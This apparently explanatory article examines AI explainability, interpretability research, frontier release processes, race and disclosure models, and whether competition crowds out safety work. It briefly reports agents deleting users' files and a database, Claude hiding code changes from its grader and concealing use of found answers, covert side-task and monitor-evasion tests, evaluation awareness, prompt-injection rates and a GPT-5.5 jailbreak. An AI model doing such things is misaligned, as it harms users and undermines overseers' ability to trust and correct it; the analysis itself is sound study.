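# Explainability and commercial pressure in the release of AI products

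## What explainability, quality and a closed design process mean

Explainability, in artificial intelligence, is the extent to which people can get a true and usable account of why an AI system produced an output. The products discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write and operate computers. The companies that train the most capable current general-purpose models are called frontier developers; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of them can fully explain what its models do. Each designs and tests its models mostly in private while rivals prepare their own releases, and people disagree about whether companies in that position will put quality first. A product can be explainable, open or good without being the other two, though the three are easy to confuse in that debate.

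### Why a trained network has no readable design

A person wrote every rule in ordinary software. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that if a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it does so because a programmer added that feature.

A language model is made differently. Developers choose an architecture, meaning how many layers of simple arithmetic units it has and how they connect, and fill it with weights, which are numbers that start out more or less random. During training, the network is given a stretch of text and computes a guess at what comes next. The training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a vast number of repetitions, the guesses are good. The developers choose the architecture, the data and the rule for adjusting the weights,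 but no one chooses the final weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts it this way: "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

A trained model is a file of billions of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run it and see its activations, the intermediate numbers that each input produces and that pass from layer to layer. But none of these numbers are labeled with what they represent. Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers found a few units, or "neurons", that matched a single word or concept, while the vast majority mixed many unrelated ones. This mixing, called superposition, lets a network hold more concepts than it has neurons. By searching for combinations of neurons that match cleaner concepts, the researchers identified more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model.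 Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more, in which case the researchers found around 3% or less of the total. Those figures date from early 2025 or before, and methods have improved since. But in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warned that it may widen as models grow.

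### Explaining a deleted syllabus

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. Claude was working as an agent, meaning it could open and change files as well as chat. Baude came back to a message that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes. When he objected, the agent's reply included the sentence "I deleted your files through my own carelessness," according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026 that he had recovered everything through Dropbox.

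The easiest thing to give Baude is a plain description of the product. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists each current model's release date, the kinds of input it takes, the broad sources of its training data and the results of selected tests. This information is useful, but none of it concerns his syllabus.

A log of the agent's commands would come closer to an explanation. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains another coding agent's failure at the level of commands. That agent wiped about 48,000 files in under two minutes because it treated junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the machine, as ordinary folders and followed them into live working files. A programmer can act on that explanation, but it doesn't show why the network produced those commands instead of safer ones.

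Interpretability research tries to explain this remaining part by looking inside a model, at its weights and activations. A researcher studying Baude's case would rerun the session, look for the internal concepts active when the model issued the deletion command, then strengthen or weaken them and see whether the model still issued it. Anthropic has done this kind of tracing on examples far simpler than a long file-editing session. In one that Amodei describes, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its internal concept for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates the one for Austin.

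Explainability concerns the explanation a person receives. The explanation Baude received was carelessness. Research on AI explanations distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation seems, or how close it is to human reasoning, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. "Carelessness" is highly plausible because a human assistant would say the same. The paper gives reasons to doubt that such self-explanations are faithful. A model has no access to the process behind its output and generates the explanation as it would any other text. Models also tend to produce answers that users want to hear, and a furious user presumably wants an apology.

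However, there is evidence that a model's explanations of its own answers carry some real information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's explanation of one answer helped to predict its answers to altered versions of the question. These explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But this finding is about averages and does not show that any particular explanation is true. There is also no agreed way to check, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every test of faithfulness relies on a stand-in, and conclusions can shift with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

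An agent that deleted a company's database in April 2026 produced a long account of what it had done, listing the rules it had broken. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) remarked that the agent "did not hallucinate". A log can show whether the agent reported its commands accurately, but not whether it ran them for the reason it gave, that it had "decided" to fix a mismatch in login details.

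The definition also requires an explanation to be usable. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a faithful explanation can still be too technical for anyone to act on. Baude can understand "carelessness", but he can't use it to predict which of his next requests will end the same way. In some industries, the law requires usable explanations. Lenders, for example, must be able to explain mortgage decisions, and Amodei says AI models aren't used there at all because they are opaque.

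### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* classifies the ways a machine-learning system can be opaque. Her classification is still the most useful one for this subject.

A company has a closed design process when it chooses to keep its training data, methods, internal tests and reasons for decisions secret. It may do this to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people gaming the system. Secrecy can also be partial. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, so readers learn the categories but not the contents.

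A system may also be opaque to people who lack the skills to read it. Most law professors, for example, would not understand Claude any better if they were given all of its code.

Burrell's remaining category is opacity to everyone, including the system's makers. It arises because the mathematics uses so many variables at once that it does not match the way people reason.

Publication ends secrecy, and teaching or expert intermediaries can help people who lack technical skills. Neither reduces the opacity that the makers themselves face. Even Anthropic's researchers, who have the weights, the data and the training code, could identify only a small fraction of the concepts they believe are in the model. A company that published everything would give the public the same access its staff already have. This would be valuable because many more people could study the model, but it would not by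 itself explain the deleted syllabus.

A company may also learn how its models work using a closed analysis method, which is a tool or study that it keeps to itself, so outsiders cannot repeat the result. Every frontier lab now has a team studying what its own AI is doing, according to the September 2026 Axios column *Behind the Curtain*. Google DeepMind has published a large set of its interpretability tools for others to use.

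### How a frontier model reaches the market

An AI company trains its network in two stages and alone decides what goes into them. Pretraining on large datasets teaches the network to use language, and post-training then shapes it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants.

Its staff also choose and run the internal tests and set the scores that count as dangerous. Many are black-box tests, which judge a model by its outputs alone. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that was not done. White-box tests also inspect the activations. Reading the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer, is an intermediate method. Monitorability is how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading that reasoning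 and the outputs. Anthropic tested this by checking whether models could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed during an assigned job. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when an automated monitor could read its reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, it succeeded 6% of the time on one test, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. In any test, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness.

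Outside tests follow a company's own tests or overlap with them. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, customers with early access tried Claude Fable 5 on their own work before its launch in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes closer work with the US government on pre-release testing. The company largely decides who gets access. Axios noted in September 2026 that no federal agency or outside consortium had required oversight of these AI companies, and that they decide when to report worrying behaviour.

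OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025). The whole review takes place inside the company. OpenAI's rule is to hold back a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and the company itself judges what is sufficient. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on risk, if InstantWiki's *The Claude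 Fable*, a secondhand summary, is correct.

The developer releases a model with a system card, a document that reports the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. These cards have grown long. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the June 2026 card ran to 319 pages. The developer mostly decides what the card contains, though the law has begun to influence this. A transparency requirement is a legal duty to publish or report information, but not to pass any test. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is the leading American example, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with it and with European rules.

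The last step is the launch. The company's leadership makes the release decision and can ship a model, delay it, restrict who may use it, or withhold it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June it released one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has those safeguards lifted.

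### The quality that buyers can see and the quality they cannot

The quality of an AI product is how reliably, safely and honestly it behaves in use, including faults that the buyer cannot see at purchase. Buyers can see its price and speed, and whether a program it writes runs or a letter it writes reads well. They can also try two rival models on the same job in an afternoon.

Honesty is harder to see. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude programming tasks where it could find a finished answer, for instance in a newer version of the same software, and counted how often it used the answer without telling the user. The user gets a working fix whether or not Claude discloses this. During some training exercises, Claude had also hidden changes to code from the automated system that graded it. When Anthropic later had its models summarise records of those sessions, Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden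 changes in 96.2% of its summaries.

Security is also mostly hidden from users. Attackers can plant instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. On one benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against its successor, Haiku 5.5. Someone who used both models to summarise documents would have had no reason to suspect such a large difference.

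A seller can know much more than any single buyer about a product's rare faults, even when it cannot explain them. If an agent wrongly deletes files once in every 10,000 tasks, a customer who tries it on 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. A company whose customers run a million tasks a day would see about a hundred cases daily, if it can detect them.

An AI product's failures may harm people who did not buy it. In April 2026, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reported that some of those firms then could not find records for customers arriving to pick up their cars. Those customers had not chosen the model and had no way to test it.

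People disagree about whether companies with closed design processes will put quality first when rivals are also releasing products, especially the parts of quality that buyers cannot see. Some expect competition to draw money, computing power, staff and time away from understanding models and towards the next release. Others expect the market to reward quality, because customers leave products that fail them and a damaged reputation is expensive. A third view is that a company can test quality without explaining the model, so poor explainability need not mean a poor product.

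## The case that competition crowds out the work of understanding models

A company needs researchers, computing power and time to understand a model before launch, but it could also use them to build the next one. Crowding out happens when competition pushes the company to shift them to the next model. Its leaders may cut research into how their models work even if they sincerely want to know, because a rival that does less of it will release first and take their customers.

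### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this worry into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. The model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, though they thought it would also fit other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

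A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, whoever built it. If a rival wins with an AI that works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. In a commercial race, e would be how much a company loses when a competitor wins.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then face the same choice and settle on the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals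 the loss, at s = µ/(e × n). If µ/(e × n) is 1 or more, they don't reduce safety at all.

When e and µ are both 1, teams in a two-team race choose a safety level of 0.5, and teams in a five-team race choose 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%, although no team cares less about disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With e at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

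| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The bottom row best matches today's AI companies, which publish benchmark scores and can try each other's models on the day of release. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake. The leader's safety level is therefore close to zero when its lead is.

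More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

The table also doesn't justify closed design processes. In the model, it helps when teams keep their capabilities secret, but AI companies advertise theirs. The model has no outsiders who could check a team's precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement needs.

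### Races without a finish line

Companies that sell AI models compete repeatedly, releasing a model, losing the lead and releasing another, rather than running a single race that ends in triumph or disaster. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, showed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the argument about competition still holds under these conditions, as long as being ahead at a given time brings at least a moderate advantage.

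In this argument, a company spends on safety, security and the study of social effects until another dollar there would bring in less than a dollar spent elsewhere. When rivals are close, speed brings in more, so the company moves resources from this work to speed. Its rivals then expect to rank lower, which gives them a reason to do the same. If all of them cut the work by a similar amount, they end up in about the same order as before, but with riskier products.

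Each company would prefer that everyone hold back, but none gains by holding back alone. Economists call this a collective action problem. Some of these problems benefit the public. A price war, for example, hurts companies but saves their customers money. A race to cut safety harms customers as well as companies, along with people who never bought the product.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race to the bottom on safety. They find it most plausible that regulation, liability and market forces make a drug company pay for more of the harm it causes. They judge these pressures to be weaker in AI, partly because neural networks are hard to explain. Buyers cannot choose to pay more for a safer system if they cannot tell how risky it is. The developer may not know either, and will invest too little in precautions if it is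 overconfident. Crowding out is therefore hard for a company to notice, because cutting its research into how models work also leaves it with less evidence that anything is wrong with them.

The paper lists five conditions that help companies cooperate: they trust each other, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose little if a rival cheats, they gain little by cheating themselves, and they all suffer if everyone cheats. Closed design processes weaken trust because a company can't see whether a rival skipped a test or moved half its interpretability team to product work, even though it can see the rival's new model within hours of launch.

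### What a week of delay costs

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in June 2026 that companies recoup a significant fraction of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he wrote. Ball was objecting to US government limits on who could use new models, but a delay that a company chooses for itself shortens the window in the same way.

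According to thezvi, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week.

Holding back one new model for a week would cost much less than $1.3 billion, because customers would keep paying for existing models. The company would lose only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model raises revenue by a fifth and stays ahead of its rivals for 12 weeks. The extra revenue is then about $260 million a week, or $3.1 billion over the 12 weeks. Rivals' release dates don't move, so a one-week delay loses about 8% of that revenue and a six-week delay loses half.

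The true cost could be higher if customers leave for good. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reported from the company's draft prospectus that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and that many of its largest customers have no long contract. Some evidence also suggests that revenue depends on being ahead of rivals. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which is slow by its standards, and thezvi links the slow growth to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' models. The link is uncertain because he also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer.

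The release window mainly limits interpretability research that cannot begin until the model is finished, such as finding out why it behaved strangely in one of the last tests. This research is also the most relevant to a release decision. A team that develops general tools can work while a model trains, without delaying the release.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies rarely discuss this trade-off in public, but a company that sells shares must tell investors what could hurt the business. The Reuters reporters Wang and Soni read a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026. In it, Anthropic said new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and no company can stay at the frontier without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It described its safety work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between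 computing power, expensive staff and safety. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, though it had said earlier that month that such work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week.

Anthropic said that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" in the version of its IPO filing submitted on October 26, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic also acknowledged new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Some abilities may be discovered only after release, and Anthropic warned that it might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

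Lawyers write risk factors to cover whatever might go wrong, because disclosure protects a company if investors later sue. A warning that safety measures could slow the company down is therefore weak evidence that they have. The statement about release cadence is stronger evidence because it describes how the business already works.

The reference to limited funds also needs qualifying. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could pay for many more interpretability researchers. It cannot easily buy more computing power, experienced staff or time before a rival's next launch. If crowding out is happening at Anthropic, it probably involves a shortage of these. The company's plans also make crowding out more likely. By thezvi's reading, its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals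 if it does not achieve this.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which does not include that promise. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical account by Tech Trenches, describes the new version's "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" as goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others continue at full speed.

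Companies in the kind of collective action problem Askell and colleagues describe use this reasoning when they decide to stop cooperating. It may also be correct. If the pause would only have handed the lead to a less careful developer, then dropping the promise did no harm, and the fault lies with the situation. Either way, a company founded largely out of concern for safety dropped its promise to stop when competition was close.

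OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

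These conditions would prevent a quiet retreat, but they also let the least careful frontier developer influence which safeguards the others require. If that developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, a company with this rule may need only slightly stronger ones, provided it can argue that the harm is now likely anyway.

The two policies show that competition can loosen a company's written safety commitments. That makes it more plausible that competition also affects research that no commitment protects, but neither policy is mainly about interpretability, so they are not direct evidence that it does.

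### Calls to slow down together

In April 2025, Amodei had described a different race, between interpretability and the intelligence of the models. He expected interpretability to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei wrote that interpretability is arguably more important than the "constant deluge of model releases" but gets less attention, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it.

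He hoped that the United States could build a lead of a year or two over China and "spend" part of it on interpretability. The logic is the same as in the race model, where a leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If both countries reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected the pressure between them to make any slowdown "essentially impossible."

By September 2026, Amodei was arguing that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to one of them, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The other two, which he said require coordination, were common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then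 an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to use some of the extra time to work on interpretability.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, who founded the rival developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. The head of Google DeepMind joined the call, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*.

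The leaders of these companies have asked for a joint slowdown even though each company could slow down alone, which suggests that competition affects how fast they move. But they also have other reasons to ask. Warning that a product is powerful can help to sell it, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of that month's alarm might be public relations. Leading companies may also benefit from rules that newer rivals find hard to meet.

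Some people making this complaint had less to gain. One was Joe Benton, a safety researcher who had recently left Anthropic to work on independent evaluations. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Benton accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety" as they compete to create systems far more intelligent than people. Although Benton had seen the work from inside, his statement is a judgement about how much investment is enough, and he gave no figures that outsiders could check.

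Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company said its call for a slower pace was largely about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected soon, not current ones. This is consistent with the essay's focus on AI that builds AI. It also leaves the pace of ordinary commercial releases, where Ball's arithmetic applies, unchanged.

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. American antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from making agreements that harm customers, and an agreement to delay products can look like one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this is clearly beneficial. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified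 pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that the law might prevent it. Amodei has asked the US government for a waiver, according to *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* in the Hindustan Times.

### The reply from the companies

Amodei does not accept that competition has made Anthropic careless. He wrote a long reply to one critic, Nathan Calvin, which thezvi published in full. In it, he described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He said this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

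He also listed choices that cost Anthropic money. Its filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Anthropic also kept its most capable models from general release for several months and, by his account, probably gave up much of its lead. He defended the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility.

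These examples show that a frontier developer will sometimes give something up for safety. The claim that a company must stay at the frontier for its caution to have influence is harder to assess, because it lets almost any fast release, or any cut to slower research, count as a contribution to safety.

Anthropic's best answer to the claim that competition crowds out this work came on November 30, 2026, when it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Areas such as safety, security and monitoring also gained staff instead of being crowded out. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*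 (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved there from making models more capable, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving.

*Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic did change it, because the company had already told investors of a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Smaller-scale research and product releases continued during the pause.

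Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at the same time, which forced some funds to buy it.

The delay counts against the crude version of the argument, which holds that no company ever slows down alone. But it fits the race model reasonably well. In that model, the leading company gives up some of its lead for safety, and thezvi had judged earlier in the autumn that Anthropic once again had the best AI model available. A delay by a company that had fallen behind would be harder to reconcile with the argument.

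### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the company that releases first gains a real advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that this advantage may not exist. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, avoid its mistakes and learn what customers want, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of being early. Ball's account suggests that the advantage in AI is real but lasts only a few months. If customers stayed with a product they trust while a rival was briefly ahead, much of the pressure to release first would disappear.

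The argument also assumes that understanding a model slows a company down. The race model builds this in by subtracting safety from capability. But research into how a model works may help its developer fix faults or win customers who need explanations. In a 2025 essay, Amodei told competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that pay for explanations, and that they should invest more in it if they did not want this to happen. Where interpretability does give a company such an advantage, competition draws resources into it.

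Companies in these models also care about little except winning. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven by profit because that is the worst case, though they do not think it is true of real companies. They add that describing companies this way can make them behave this way.

Another explanation for the poor understanding of models is that the problem is hard. University researchers have no release dates to meet, and Amodei notes that they can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources, yet they have not explained large models either. This comparison is imperfect, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the weights of the best commercial models. Still, if companies doubled their interpretability budgets and learned little more, competition would not be the main reason their models remain opaque.

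Records of how companies divide their staff and computing power could settle much of this question. If competition crowds out the work of understanding models, the share a company devotes to that work should fall when rivals catch up and rise when it pulls ahead. The argument would be much weaker if that share stayed level or grew as competition increased, or if a company in second or third place held back a finished model because it could not explain something it had seen in testing.

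## The case that companies will pursue quality without being made to

Faults in a product cost the seller money because customers leave, injured people sue, and rivals advertise more reliable products. A company that neglects to understand its models so that it can release them sooner may therefore lose money later, which gives it a reason to do the work even if no law requires it. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic takes this position in its prospectus, where the company says of building trustworthy AI that "the market will reward it."

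### Customers who can leave

Businesses can punish a company for a poor product more effectively than individuals can. A firm that runs an agent on thousands of tasks a week will meet rare faults that one person would never see, and it loses staff time to them. Businesses also provide much of AI companies' revenue. The Insider's *OpenAI и Anthropic создают совместные предприятия с фондами прямых инвестиций*, citing Reuters, reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, who provided about 80% of its revenue. OpenAI earned $10 billion of its $25 billion in annual revenue from businesses.

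Business customers' preferences can change quickly. In May 2026, Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business usage for the first time, according to the corporate card issuer Ramp. So a leading position isn't secure, though the figures don't show what attracted the customers, who may have wanted reliability or just better code.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough by itself to keep a seller honest. In their model, no court enforces promises about quality, and managers place no value on honesty. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they learn it afterwards and tell each other. A company that cheats saves the cost of quality for one period, then loses all its later sales of high-quality products.

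Honesty is more profitable than cheating as long as one period of cheating earns less than (1 + r)/r times the profit of an honest period, where r is the interest rate. At 5% a year, the threshold is 21 times the honest profit. Few ways of cutting corners are that profitable, so reputation looks like strong protection.

However, the company must have a profit to lose. If rivals push the price down to the cost of making a good product, a company earns nothing extra by being honest and can always make more by cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers must pay a premium for quality, or the company must have spent money on something it can't resell, such as a brand. If Dean Ball is right that profit margins shrink within months of a release, the premium on any one model doesn't last long.

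The company must also expect to collect its later profits. If it thinks there is an even chance each year that a rival will take its customers anyway, the multiple falls from 21 to about 1.9. A close race therefore weakens the effect of reputation and also makes delay more expensive.

### Why a good company would speak up

A company's reputation suffers only after the company has let customers down. Economists have another argument, called unravelling, that companies will reveal their quality before anyone buys. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) both set it out.

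Grossman imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the number of apples but can't lie, because the buyer will count them later. A seller whose box holds three apples would gain by saying "at least three", so if the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty.

The same thing happens with many companies. Suppose their products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect, and every company can prove its quality for free. If all the companies stay silent, buyers pay the average, $50. A company with a quality of 80 then loses $30 by staying silent, so it discloses its quality, and so does every other company above 50. The silent companies now range from 0 to 50, and buyers pay them only $25. Those above 25 then disclose, buyers pay the rest $12.50, and so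 on.

*Module 4*, a set of lecture slides by Jiang (2025), gives a short proof that disclosure cannot stop partway down the quality scale. Let t be the quality at which a company is indifferent to disclosing. The company receives t if it discloses and t/2, the average quality of the silent companies, if it does not. These are equal only when t is 0, so every company with quality above 0 discloses.

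Grossman showed that even a monopolist would disclose its product's quality without a regulator, because buyers would assume the worst about anything it left out. He concluded that there is no case for a law requiring disclosure when disclosure costs nothing.

### What disclosure costs

In practice, disclosure has a cost. Celik (2014), in *A More General Framework*, credits the economist Boyan Jovanovic with showing in 1982 that even a small cost stops the unravelling. If disclosure costs c, a company at the threshold t receives t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. Setting these equal gives t = 2c.

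If disclosure costs 20, every company with quality below 40 stays silent. A company at 40 would keep 20 after disclosing, the same amount buyers pay for a product whose maker stays silent. A company at 35 would keep only 15, so it doesn't disclose. At a cost of 5, only the bottom tenth of companies stay silent, and at any cost above 50, all of them do.

For an AI company, the larger part of c is probably what rivals learn from a disclosure, rather than the cost of writing up test results. Rivals can learn little from a benchmark score about how to build a better AI system, but details of the training data and methods could save them months. The model therefore predicts that companies will publish many results and few methods, much as today's developers do.

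Disclosure may also hurt the best company most, since it has the most worth copying. If disclosure cut the value of its product by 60%, from 100 to 40, the company would do better to stay silent and get the 50 it would receive when every company stays silent, so no company would disclose.

Companies that stay silent also have no reward for improving their products. When c is 20, buyers pay 20 for every product whose maker stays silent, so a silent company that raises its quality from 10 to 35 gains nothing.

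Withholding information about quality doesn't always harm society, though. If every buyer purchases one unit whatever they learn, disclosure only changes who gets the money, and what companies spend on it is wasted. Celik shows that companies can disclose too little when some products are so bad that an informed buyer would not want them, or when buyers expect most products to be poor. The first condition could easily hold for AI agents, since a firm that knew how often an agent deletes files might not give it access to any.

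### When silence is not bad news

*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that unravelling requires anti-fraud rules strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Someone must also be able to check their claims. Grossman contrasts a doctor who states where he studied with one who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim too vague to verify.

Buyers can check a claim that a model scored 85% on a public benchmark more easily than a claim that its safeguards work. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak, or general way around the safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the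 institute could not properly test the final version, so buyers had to rely on OpenAI's word.

Buyers must also be sure that the company knows its own quality, which is doubtful when nobody fully understands the product. Suppose buyers think that half of all companies have never measured their quality. A silent company may then be hiding a bad result or have no result to report. Buyers will pay it a price equal to the average quality of the companies that don't know their quality, whose mean is 50, and those that know theirs is below that price. This average is about 41. A company that knows its quality is below 41 can therefore stay silent, because buyers can't distinguish it from one that has never measured.

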